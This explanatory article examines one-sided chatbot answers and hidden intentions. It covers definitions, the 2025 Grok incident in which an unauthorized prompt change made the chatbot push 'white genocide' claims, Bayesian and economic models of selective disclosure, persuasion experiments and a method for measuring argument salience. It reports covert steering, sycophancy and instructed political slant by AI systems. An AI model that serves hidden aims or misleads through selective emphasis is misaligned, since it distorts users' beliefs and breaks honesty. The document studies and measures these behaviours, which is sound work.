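# One-sided information and hidden intentions in chatbot answers: definitions, measurement and effects on users' beliefs

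## What counts as a one-sided answer and as a hidden intention

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and requests in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to produce likely continuations of the text they are given. People use chatbots to look things up, compare products and think through political and personal questions. Factual errors are the most familiar problem with the answers. An answer can also mislead when every sentence in it is true, because it gives only one side of a question or serves an aim the user has not been told about.

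### One question, three answers

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether schools should require uniforms. In a balanced answer, the chatbot might say that uniforms make differences in family income less visible, save time in the morning and help staff recognise strangers. It would add that parents have to buy clothes their children wear nowhere else, that pupils lose a way of expressing themselves, and that teachers spend time enforcing the rules. A shorter answer might contain only the points in favour. Those points are just as true, but a parent who had not thought about the cost would not learn about it from the chatbot. Now suppose a uniform manufacturer pays the chatbot's operator, who has told the chatbot to favour uniforms. The parent receives the same shorter answer, word for word, and sees no mention of the arrangement.

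The shorter answer is one-sided whether or not the manufacturer paid for it. A *one-sided answer* is an answer to a contested question that leaves out, shortens or dismisses the considerations on one side, whether or not each statement in it is true. If the manufacturer paid, the answer also has a *hidden intention*, which is an aim that an answer serves without the user being told. Someone may have instructed the chatbot to pursue that aim, or it may have arisen in training. The sponsored and unsponsored texts are identical, so readers can't tell them apart without knowing something about where the answer came from.

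One-sidedness and hidden intentions can occur separately. A pupil preparing for a debate may ask for the best case for uniforms and get an openly one-sided answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not consider a persuasive essay written on request dishonest, because both parties know that it does not express the writer's own view. Conversely, the sponsored chatbot could list every consideration on both sides and then recommend the manufacturer's shop. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, describe a cooking assistant that names a particular brand of appliance in otherwise neutral advice without disclosing the sponsorship. They also count strategic vagueness as a hidden intention, where phrases such as "it depends" look even-handed and spare the chatbot's maker from standing behind a claim. That case is harder to accept without further evidence, because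 an honest answer to an uncertain question uses the same phrases.

The definition applies only to contested questions. An answer that dismisses the idea of a flat Earth is therefore not one-sided, and an answer that gave the idea equal space would mislead. For many questions, though, people disagree about whether there is a serious second side, so a judgement that an answer is one-sided depends on whether the judge believes there is one.

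### Falsehood, stereotypes, flattery and force

An answer can be one-sided or serve a hidden intention without containing a false statement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who tries to keep someone off a plane by talking about recent crashes that really happened. The paper adopts a definition of deception as an attempt to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, so true statements can deceive too. Anthropic's published norms for Claude likewise rule out false impressions created through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis". Conversely, a chatbot can get facts wrong on both sides of a question without favouring either side or serving any aim.

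In research on language models, "bias" often refers to stereotypes about social groups, such as stories in which the doctors are always men and the nurses always women. These stories don't address a contested question, so they can't leave out one side of it. An answer about immigration might well contain both a stereotype and a one-sided choice of facts, but finding one does not show that the other is present.

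Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks, is easier to confuse with slant. When two users with opposite opinions ask the same question, a sycophantic chatbot leans towards each user's opinion, whereas a chatbot with a fixed slant leans the same way for both. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model that had endorsed plainly harmful ideas, such as hugging a cactus. Srivastav and colleagues criticize the label "sycophancy" for covering several different things, such as reinforcing a user's political beliefs and working on a user's emotions. A flattering answer may be one-sided, and it may serve an undisclosed aim such as keeping the user in the conversation, but agreement alone doesn't establish either.

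Arguing forcefully is different from giving a one-sided answer or hiding an intention. An advocate can argue hard while naming the strongest opposing points and saying plainly which side they are on. Carroll and colleagues observe that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking persuade by means other than reasoning but are not clearly manipulative. The distinction matters in experiments because a chatbot instructed to change someone's mind will often select facts, argue forcefully and not disclose the instruction, and it may also invent a statistic. If users change their minds, the change alone does not show which of these caused it.

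### Selection and salience

The idea that emphasis can slant a truthful text comes from the study of news. In *Framing*, the communication scholar Entman (1993) proposed that framing means selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient in a text, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame or what should happen next. Making information salient means making it "more noticeable, meaningful, or memorable to audiences". A writer can do this by placing a point early, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reports that used it presented certain civil wars as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and endorsed American support for the other side.

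Entman also draws on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of the participants, 72 percent chose the certain programme. When the researchers described the same options by the number of deaths, so that 400 people would certainly die under the first programme, only 22 percent chose it. A careful reader could convert either description into the other, so the experiment is good evidence about wording but weaker evidence about omission. Readers of a one-sided answer cannot work out a missing consideration they have never met. Entman argues that what a frame excludes may matter as much as what it includes, because people who know little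 about the alternatives respond to the interpretation in front of them.

On this account, a text can also present two sides fairly and still be narrow. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American news covered a real dispute over whether to go to war at once or to impose sanctions first, with war probably to follow. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was hardly part of that dispute. A chatbot that presented only these two options, however evenly, would leave the same gap.

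Entman cautions that salience depends on the reader as well as the text. A reader can notice a passing remark because it fits their existing ideas, and can miss a point that the writer stressed. Finding a frame in a text therefore does not prove that it influenced anybody.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) apply the concept to chatbots in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (LLM stands for large language model). They define *argument salience* as how an answer distributes emphasis over arguments, which it can do by including them, placing them early, developing them or dismissing them. One of their examples is an answer of about 200 words from the model Grok 4 on abolishing capital punishment. It includes arguments on both sides, but it mentions two arguments for abolition only to dismiss them. Someone who checked only whether both sides appear would judge the answer balanced.

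### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

One objection to attributing hidden intentions to a machine is that machines do not intend anything. Carroll and colleagues address this problem by reviewing earlier definitions of manipulation, in which they find four elements.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. Many developers train chatbots on human approval, so if people approve of confident answers even when they are wrong, training rewards a confident tone. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because the system may never produce it during training. A model can also learn manipulative behaviour without any such reward, by imitating the text it was trained on.

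*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, in which people know about the influence and accept it, and from coercion, in which they know about it but do not accept it. It remains unclear how much someone must know about the influence. A user may not know about the system's instructions, its training process, or even that a system is involved.

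*Harm* is the most disputed element. Making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of registered donors, largely through inertia, and many people would call the result good. To establish harm, a researcher must estimate what a person would have believed without the system, and then judge that the person's actual belief is worse. Nobody can make that judgement neutrally on political questions.

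The remaining element is *intent*. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when one can understand the system as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they state that this implies nothing about whether it has a mind or moral status. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies the idea to the European Union's ban on purposefully manipulative techniques and distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident. Without a requirement like this, a system that gave one misleading answer while trying things at random would count as a manipulator.

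Evidence of an aim can come from three places: the chatbot's instructions, its training incentives and its behaviour. Instructions are the most direct evidence. If an operator has written "favour uniforms", the aim is the operator's, whether or not the chatbot has a mind. Training incentives are less direct, because a model may not pursue the reward it was trained on. Behaviour can be tested by changing the circumstances and checking whether the answers change as the supposed aim would predict. If a chatbot praises uniforms to undecided parents and drops the subject with parents who have already bought them, a selling aim explains the difference better than chance does. A single answer is poor evidence. When Srivastav and colleagues repeatedly put the same prompts to deployed models, the behaviour they were looking for appeared in only some runs. Even a stable pattern may have no objective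 behind it, since a model that learned from slanted text can regularly repeat the slant without any purpose. A tendency in the answers is therefore, on its own, the weakest basis for using the term "hidden intention", and an explicit instruction is the strongest.

A hidden intention need not be harmful. A chatbot with secret instructions to encourage vaccination would have one. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user, without mentioning harm. It is harder to decide what counts as telling the user. Anthropic permits businesses that build on Claude to have it promote their own products over those of competitors, and argues that this is not dishonest because Anthropic publishes the rules on what such businesses may do. Most users have presumably never read those rules, so the aim remains undisclosed to them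 in the conversation, though it is mild and easy to guess on a company's own website. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to avoid "steering users with an agenda".

### Where slant comes from

Slant in an answer can come from at least four sources. Operators can put it into the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the conversation begins and that the user normally does not see. Training can produce it, through the text a model learns from or through ratings that reward some answers over others. It can also come from documents that the chatbot retrieves while composing an answer. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, an outdated instruction in the summer of 2025 led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on the social network X, including extremist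 posts. Finally, the user's own wording can slant the answer. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, asked five models 30 polemical questions, with and without a list of arguments for one side in the prompt. When the model gpt-oss-120b had to answer yes or no, its share of answers on the favoured side rose from 13 to 60 percent when the arguments appeared in a block beside the question. Arguments taken from other questions had less effect, which suggests that the content mattered and not just the fact that the user was pushing for one side. These sources can also combine, so the origin of a slant cannot be identified from the answer alone.

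### Grok in May 2025

The best-known public case of an instructed slant concerns Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which people on X can address in public posts. On 14 May 2025, users noticed it answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim about violence against white farmers that Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) describes as misleading and frequently debunked. One user had asked where a photograph of a grassy landscape was taken. Newsday (2025) reported that others had asked about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent a picture from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and received a paragraph about farm attacks. Chatbot output normally varies, but these replies kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck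 concluded that someone had written the response into Grok. Reporters at CNBC reproduced the behaviour from several accounts.

xAI explained itself the following evening in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced in full. At about 3:15 on the morning of 14 May, Pacific time, someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies. The change had bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It named nobody and did not publish the wording of the change. There had been a similar case in February, when xAI also blamed an employee after Grok received an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

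Grok's own explanations were weak evidence. On the Wednesday, its answer to CNBC was that it appeared to have instructions to address the topic, but by Thursday morning its answer had changed. After xAI's statement, its answer was that a "rogue employee" was responsible, which may have been a rewording of the company's explanation. The case is strong because outsiders could reproduce a regular pattern and the company confirmed that an instruction existed. It is still unknown whose aim the instruction served.

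The reply that Golbeck received began by calling the claim "highly controversial" and went on to report what "some argue", so its wording was more hedged than that of many ordinary answers. People could notice the instruction because the text was irrelevant to dog shows and baseball. If the same text had appeared only when people asked about South Africa, far fewer of them would have had reason to suspect anything.

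### Terms for reading the experiments

Researchers use a *randomised comparison* to test whether such answers change what people think. They assign participants at random to different chatbots, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, and compare the groups afterwards. The chatbots usually differ only in the system prompt. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), for example, some participants used an unmodified chatbot and others used one instructed to argue unobtrusively against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Researchers usually measure the *belief shift*, a person's rating of a statement after the conversation minus their rating before it. They need a comparison group because ratings drift even when nobody tries to influence them. Because assignment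 is random, researchers can conclude that the difference between the chatbots caused the difference between the groups, but if one chatbot was both more selective and more forceful, they cannot tell how much each trait contributed.

Studies use different rating scales, so researchers convert effects into *standard deviations* (SD), the usual spread of answers in a group:

effect in SD = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation

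Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on their five-point scale) after eight weeks with the covert chatbot, and 0.36 standard deviations (0.49 points) after a single openly persuasive conversation. If opinions follow a bell curve, the smaller shift takes someone from the middle of the group to above about 51 percent of it, and the larger shift to above about 64 percent.

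Studies of the answers themselves depend on people who label them, and labels are only useful if different people would assign the same ones. Raw agreement flatters the annotators when the property is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 answers as one-sided and agree on 92 of the 100. By chance alone they would have agreed on about 82, because both leave most answers unmarked. *Kappa* corrects for this:

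kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Thousands of answers are too many for people to label, so researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels or scores other models' answers. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan compared their judge with two human annotators on 200 items. The judge and the annotators each decided whether an answer asserts, dismisses or omits a given argument. Agreement (kappa) was 0.90 between the judge and one annotator, 0.89 between the judge and the other, and 0.85 between the two annotators. That is a good result for a narrow task with explicit criteria, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct, because the judge and the annotators could make the same mistakes.

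## How a selection of true facts shifts a belief

How much a fact tells a reader depends on how it reached them. Praise for a restaurant from a randomly chosen diner is fair evidence about the food. The same sentence on the restaurant's own website is weaker, because the owner could have found a happy diner to quote even if most diners were unhappy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives, turns this into arithmetic. Its simplest form uses odds:

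odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. If the evidence is equally likely whether the belief is true or false, the ratio is 1 and the belief should not change. When someone has selected the facts, the evidence is that these particular facts reached the reader, and the probability of that depends on how they were selected as well as on what is true.

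### Three favourable considerations

Suppose a policy is either good or bad, and a reader initially thinks the two are equally likely. Ten considerations bear on the question. Each is favourable with probability 0.6 if the policy is good and 0.4 if it is bad, independently of the others. The reader asks a chatbot about the policy, and it presents three of these considerations, all true and all favourable.

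A trusting reader assumes the three considerations are a random sample. In a random sample, all three would be favourable with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 if the policy is good and 0.4³ = 0.064 if it is bad. The likelihood ratio is 0.216 ÷ 0.064, or about 3.4, so the reader's even odds become about 3.4 to 1. The reader is now 77 percent sure that the policy is good.

An informed reader knows that this chatbot shows three favourable considerations whenever three exist. All this reader learns is that at least three of the ten are favourable, which is likely in either case. If the policy is good, the probability of finding fewer than three is

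0.4¹⁰ + 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ + 45 × 0.6² × 0.4⁸ = 0.012

and the same sum with 0.6 and 0.4 exchanged gives 0.167 for a bad policy. The chatbot can therefore produce its three favourable considerations with probability 0.988 if the policy is good and 0.833 if it is bad. The ratio is only 1.19, and the informed reader goes to 54 percent.

Most users don't know whether their chatbot picks facts at random or selects favourable ones. An unsure reader who thinks the two equally likely averages the probabilities of an all-favourable answer from each kind of chatbot. That gives (0.216 + 0.988) ÷ 2 = 0.602 for a good policy and (0.064 + 0.833) ÷ 2 = 0.448 for a bad one, a ratio of 1.34 and a belief of 57 percent. This is much closer to the informed reader's 54 percent than to the trusting reader's 77 percent, because the answer is also evidence about the chatbot. A random selection would be all favourable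 in 14 percent of cases and a deliberate one in 91 percent, so the unsure reader should now be 87 percent confident that the chatbot selects favourable facts.

The facts the trusting reader has learned about the policy are all true. The reader is mistaken about how the chatbot chose them, and checking each sentence of the answer would not reveal this. The mistake can greatly distort the reader's belief. A bad policy has four favourable considerations out of ten on average, and a reader who saw all ten with that split would drop to 31 percent confidence that the policy is good. Yet the selective chatbot can find three favourable points for a bad policy 83 percent of the time, and each time the trusting reader ends up at 77 percent.

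Unlike in the example, the arguments on a real question overlap and differ in weight, and nobody knows the probabilities. A reader who has already heard the seven missing considerations also loses nothing when the chatbot leaves them out. The arithmetic therefore applies best to unfamiliar subjects, which are presumably also the ones people ask about most often.

### Reading silence as bad news

The informed reader treats selected facts as weak support for the policy. In some circumstances, a reader should even count them against it. Economists worked out why by studying sellers who know more than their customers.

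Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Customers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say nothing or say something vague, but may not lie. A seller with 100 apples gains by saying so, because customers would otherwise assume there were fewer. Customers then infer that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 gains by speaking too. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, until only sellers of empty boxes stay silent. Economists call this process unravelling. Vague claims are interpreted the same way. A customer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven. Grossman concludes that even a monopolist who will never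 meet the customer again cannot mislead a rational customer by staying silent.

Milgrom (1981) reached this result in the same year, in *Good News and Bad News*, for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming the worst about whatever is missing. The salesman can then do no better than disclose everything relevant.

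This reasoning greatly changes the result of the worked example. Suppose the reader knows that there are ten considerations and that the chatbot lists every favourable one it can find. If it lists three, the other seven must be unfavourable. Each favourable consideration multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5, so the odds fall to 1.5³ ÷ 1.5⁷, or about 0.2 to 1. That is a probability of 16 percent, compared with the 77 percent that the trusting reader reached from the same three facts.

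The result depends on several conditions that chatbot users seldom meet. The reader must know the motive behind the answer. A customer knows that an apple seller would like the box to seem full, but a parent asking about school uniforms does not know that a manufacturer has paid for the answer, and so would not know which omissions to suspect. The reader must also know what evidence exists, but people often ask a chatbot because they don't know what the considerations are. Milgrom points out that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests, but does not work out, a version in which the buyer cannot tell how many facts the salesman has.

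Disclosure must also be easy. Grossman notes that a doctor could not explain a contribution to the study of ulcers without giving the patient something like four years of medical school. Milgrom analyses a case where the buyer can take in only a fixed number of facts. In one equilibrium, or stable pair of strategies, the salesman always reports the most favourable facts that fit. The informed reader at 54 percent is in this situation, with room for three facts. That reader can no longer assume the worst about the other seven, because any answer of that length would have left seven out. Most chatbot answers are also limited in length, so a user who assumed the worst about every omission would misjudge honest answers.

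Finally, the theory describes someone who decides whether to disclose information and loses money by withholding it. That description fits an operator who sells uniforms reasonably well, but not a model that leans one way because of its training text, since nobody is considering what customers will infer from the model's omissions. Readers may have reason to be sceptical of such a model, but their scepticism does not make it disclose more.

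### Persuading a reader who knows the rule

A reader who knows the rule of selection avoids most of the error, but the selector can still gain. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the correct verdict. Both start from a 30 percent probability that the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which witnesses to call and which tests to run, and must by law report the outcome in full. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose and why.

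If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less precise investigation that indicates guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It indicates guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 percent of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore makes no error of reasoning but still convicts 60 percent of defendants, knowing that 70 percent are innocent.

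The prosecutor hasn't changed the judge's average belief in the defendant's guilt. The judge's belief is 50 percent in the 60 percent of cases that end in conviction and zero in the rest, which averages to the original 30 percent. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a rational reader's average belief always equals the original one, whatever the investigation. The prosecutor controls how the beliefs spread around that average, and the spread matters when the decision depends on a threshold.

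The policy example works the same way. Suppose the informed reader will sign a petition for the policy if at least 54 percent sure that it is good. Given all ten considerations, the reader would sign only when six or more were favourable, which happens 40 percent of the time. With the selective chatbot, the reader signs 91 percent of the time. In the other 9 percent, the chatbot cannot find three favourable points and the reader's belief drops to about 7 percent, so the average belief remains 50 percent. Selection does raise the trusting reader's average belief, because that reader takes the frequent favourable answers at face value.

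Grossman's apple seller knows the contents of the box before deciding what to say, whereas the prosecutor commits to a method of investigation before knowing the result and cannot hide the result afterwards. An operator who writes a chatbot's system prompt is in some ways closer to the prosecutor, because the instruction is in place before users ask their questions. But the judge sees the choice of investigation, while the user normally does not see the system prompt. The model is therefore relevant to proposals to publish such prompts, as xAI promised to do with Grok's. Publication would correct much of the overconfidence of trusting readers who read and understood the prompt, but the operator could still gain where a small push is enough to change a decision.

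Kamenica (2019), a review of the later work, describes its subject as decision makers who understand how the information is generated and respond to it rationally. That is a lot to assume of someone reading a chatbot's answer. A second difficulty is defining the possible states. The judge's problem has two, guilty and innocent, with agreed probabilities. In *Bayesian persuasion*, an online post that applies the model to persuasive AI, the economist Tadepalli expects that defining the set of possible states would be practically impossible in most cases. For a question such as whether immigration is good for a country, it is unclear what those states would be.

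### What people do with missing information

Experiments can test whether people behave like the trusting reader or the informed one. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling in a simple game. A sender with private information could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had disclosed, if anything. In theory, receivers should have treated silence as the worst possible news, and senders should have stopped withholding information.

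Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what had been withheld, unless they received repeated feedback. Unravelling stopped partway because senders correctly expected that withholding information would work. This suggests that people who select information can learn to rely on receivers' lack of scepticism, which is more worrying than an ordinary lapse of attention. Chatbot users also get very little such feedback, and a person who reads a one-sided answer about a policy may never find out what it omitted.

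*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) removed most of the remaining reasons people might have for failing to allow for missing facts. In this experiment at the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more the closer they came to guessing the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerised information source then showed them more of the numbers. If the participant had guessed high, it showed every remaining number above 100, and if there were fewer than three of these, it added lower ones to make three in all. If the participant had guessed low, it did the reverse. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

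They also had enough information to correct for it. After a high guess, a missing number must be 50, 70 or 90, so the best estimate for it is 70. In one task the first number was 150, and the source then showed 110, 150 and 110. Using 70 for each of the two missing numbers gives an average of 110, which happened to be exactly right. Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. The 74 participants in this group (*Selected*) guessed 119 on average. A comparison group of 38 people (*Control*) had the same information in visible form, because the source displayed a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing number. This group guessed 110 on average.

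Enke placed every guess on a scale from 0, for a fully correct inference, to 1, for simply averaging the visible numbers. Across the eight tasks, the two groups differed by roughly 0.4 to 0.6. That average combines two kinds of people. Among participants who followed a stable method, a little over half of the total, 87 percent either corrected for the selection exactly or ignored the missing numbers entirely, and very few made a partial correction. In the policy example, the population looks more like a mixture of trusting readers at 77 percent and informed readers at 54 percent than a crowd of people at 65 percent.

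Enke concludes that many participants ignored the missing numbers because those numbers never came to mind. The correction does not seem to have been too difficult, since almost 80 percent of participants answered correctly when asked directly for the average of numbers that were all above 100, or all below it. Another version of the experiment removed the selection problem. Participants saw four numbers chosen at random from eight and had to estimate the average of all eight, so they only had to put in 100 for each number they didn't see. Just as many people still averaged only the numbers they saw.

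Two further tests support this. In one, every missing number after a high guess was 70, but the visible numbers were either a row of identical 130s or awkward ones such as 104, 114 and 148. The correction was equally easy in both cases, yet neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 points higher with the awkward numbers, apparently because the arithmetic used up attention. In the other, Enke added an on-screen hint to pay attention to the numbers that the source did not show. Average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30, and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Participants who first completed six practice tasks and saw the true answer to each did no better afterwards, perhaps because six tasks were too few. Feedback did help the receivers studied by Jin and colleagues.

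Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game in which participants could learn from other people's outcomes. The neglect was more severe when the other people were more sophisticated, presumably because skilled investors avoid bad projects, which makes their recorded outcomes look better.

Enke's experiment is worrying for chatbots mainly because its conditions favoured accurate judgement. Participants knew the selection rule and had money at stake, while chatbot users have at best a vague idea that an answer could be slanted. The results on awkward numbers suggest that a dense, technical answer could make readers pay less attention to what it omits. The results on the hint suggest that a reminder works better if it points to the missing material. Neither result necessarily applies to prose.

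There are also reasons to expect chatbot users to neglect missing information less than Enke's participants did. The missing numbers in his experiment meant nothing to participants, whereas a parent reading a list of arguments for school uniforms may well remember that uniforms cost money. A user can also ask for the other side, which participants could not do. The information source responded to each participant's first guess, so it resembled a sycophantic chatbot more than one with a fixed slant. These experiments show that people tend to overlook missing information under controlled conditions, but they don't measure how strong that tendency is in a conversation about a subject on which the user already has opinions.

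### One-sided and two-sided messages

Research on persuasion has tested material closer to a chatbot's answer. In *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949), Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield reported an early comparison of two versions of a radio programme, played to American soldiers, which argued that the war against Japan would be long. One version gave only the arguments for this view, and the other also included arguments against it. Neither was clearly better overall, but the two-sided version worked better on men who had disagreed at the start, and the one-sided version worked better on men who had already agreed.

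Later researchers distinguished two types of two-sided message. Refutational messages raise opposing arguments and answer them, while nonrefutational messages mention opposing arguments without answering them. In 1999, Daniel O'Keefe pooled fifty years of this work in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. It covered 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. On subjects other than advertising, O'Keefe found that refutational messages were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided ones, while nonrefutational messages were less persuasive and no more credible. For advertising, the few available studies of refutational messages showed no reliable difference.

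Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, had earlier found the same order in an experiment with 17 messages. Refutational messages persuaded most, one-sided messages came next, and nonrefutational messages persuaded least. Using many messages matters because a result from a single pair of texts could be due to their particular wording.

One-sided messages persuade more than nonrefutational ones, which agrees with the Bayesian account. A nonrefutational message mainly adds the opposing considerations, and readers who see them are less persuaded, so leaving them out helps the persuader. The advantage of refutational messages over one-sided ones is harder to interpret. A refutational message acknowledges the other side, but it also adds arguments in reply, and either could explain the gain. Readers who see objections in the text may also stop wondering what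 the writer has left out. That explanation fits the higher credibility, but the comparison does not isolate it.

None of these differences is large. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to present one side or both. The average effect of a choice was typically a correlation of about 0.10, or about 0.2 standard deviations for two groups of equal size. They also warn that the option that is generally more persuasive may not be more persuasive in a particular case.

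If the ranking does carry over, the most persuasive slanted answer would raise the other side's objections and counter them rather than omit them. Grok 4's answer on capital punishment did this with two of the arguments for abolition. But a chatbot may dismiss an argument in half a sentence, which probably doesn't have the same effect as a reasoned reply.

These studies typically give people a finished message that argues openly for a position, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question usually expects information and so has less reason to wonder what an advocate would have left out. Leaving out objections could therefore be more effective in a chatbot's answer than in a speech or an advertisement, and raising objections to refute them could have less of an advantage. To test this, researchers would have to give users one-sided, refutational and nonrefutational answers to the same question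 from the same chatbot, keeping the length and the force of the argument equal.

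## Measuring the balance of arguments inside an answer

In the experiments on one-sided and two-sided messages, researchers wrote the texts, so they knew which arguments each one lacked. Nobody knows this in advance about a chatbot's answer, so a researcher needs a list of the arguments it could have contained and a way to measure how much space each one received. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan developed a procedure for both and applied it to 6,645 answers from eight models.

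### Key points and verdicts

Their list comes from ArgKP, an existing collection of debating topics. Crowd workers wrote short arguments on each topic, and a professional debater then condensed the debate into *key points*, each stating one main consideration for or against a proposal. The list covers 28 topics and has 243 key points, 127 for the proposals and 116 against. On school uniforms, it has five key points for abandoning them, such as the expense and the harm to self-expression, and five for keeping them, such as less bullying and a sense of equality. On abolishing nuclear weapons, it has only three, two for and one against.

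The researchers turned each topic into a neutral question, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?", and added instructions about reading level and format. Five versions of the prompt capped the answer at 50, 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 words, and a sixth set no cap. Each model answered every version five times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. This would have given 6,720 answers, but two Google models refused some questions about prostitution and choosing a baby's sex.

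An LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, compared each answer with every key point on its topic. It marked a point as asserted if the answer made the claim itself, as dismissed if the answer mentioned it only to counter it, and otherwise as absent. A point that appears in a concession can be either asserted or dismissed. For example, "While some argue X, this is a genuine concern" asserts X, whereas a sentence that concedes that uniforms may limit self-expression, but adds that pupils can express themselves through art and sport, dismisses the point. An answer does not assert a point just by touching on the same subject, so one that calls homeschools hard to inspect does not assert that parents are unqualified to teach.

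The *argument presence map* records how often each model asserts each key point at each length:

presence of key point a = answers that assert a ÷ number of answers

If a model mentions the cost of uniforms in four of its five 100-word answers, the entry is 0.8. *Coverage* averages these entries over a topic's key points and then over topics:

coverage = average over topics of (sum of presence values ÷ number of key points)

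The coverage of a single answer is the share of the listed key points that it asserts. Coverage alone does not reveal one-sidedness, because an answer that asserts four of eight key points may have taken two from each side or all four from one.

### Counting the words

To measure emphasis, the judge first labels every sentence. An *argument* sentence presents a consideration, an *editorial* sentence commits the answer to a position, and a *structural* sentence only organises the text. "Schools should keep uniforms" is editorial, and so is a sentence that recommends a compromise. "It is up to each school to decide" is structural because it leaves the decision to the reader.

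The judge then assigns a role to each word in the argument sentences. Some words express a single key point. Others serve several at once, like "uniforms" in "uniforms reduce bullying and help pupils focus". The judge sets aside hedges, connecting words and arguments that are not on the list. The *substance size* S(a) is the number of words that the answer devotes to key point a:

S(a) = words expressing only a + sum over shared phrases of (words in the phrase ÷ key points sharing it)

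Dividing by the length of the whole answer, W, gives the share of the answer that the point receives:

λ(a) = S(a) ÷ W

Suppose a topic has eight key points, four on each side, and a 100-word answer raises four of them. The first supporting point has 22 words of its own and the second has 12. They also share a four-word phrase, and splitting it evenly brings their totals to 24 and 14. The answer asserts one opposing point in 12 words and dismisses another in 10. The remaining 40 words are introduction, conclusion and connecting words.

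Coverage is 3 of 8, or 37.5 percent, because the dismissed point does not count. The first supporting point takes up 24 percent of the answer. The supporting side's share of the argument depends on whether the dismissed point counts:

all points raised: (24 + 14) ÷ (24 + 14 + 12 + 10) = 38 ÷ 60 = 63 percent

asserted points only: (24 + 14) ÷ (24 + 14 + 12) = 38 ÷ 50 = 76 percent

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan call the change between the two calculations *assertion asymmetry*. They score the split from −1, where one side has all the space, to +1, where the other side does. The invented answer scores 0.27 in the first calculation and 0.52 in the second, an asymmetry of 0.25.

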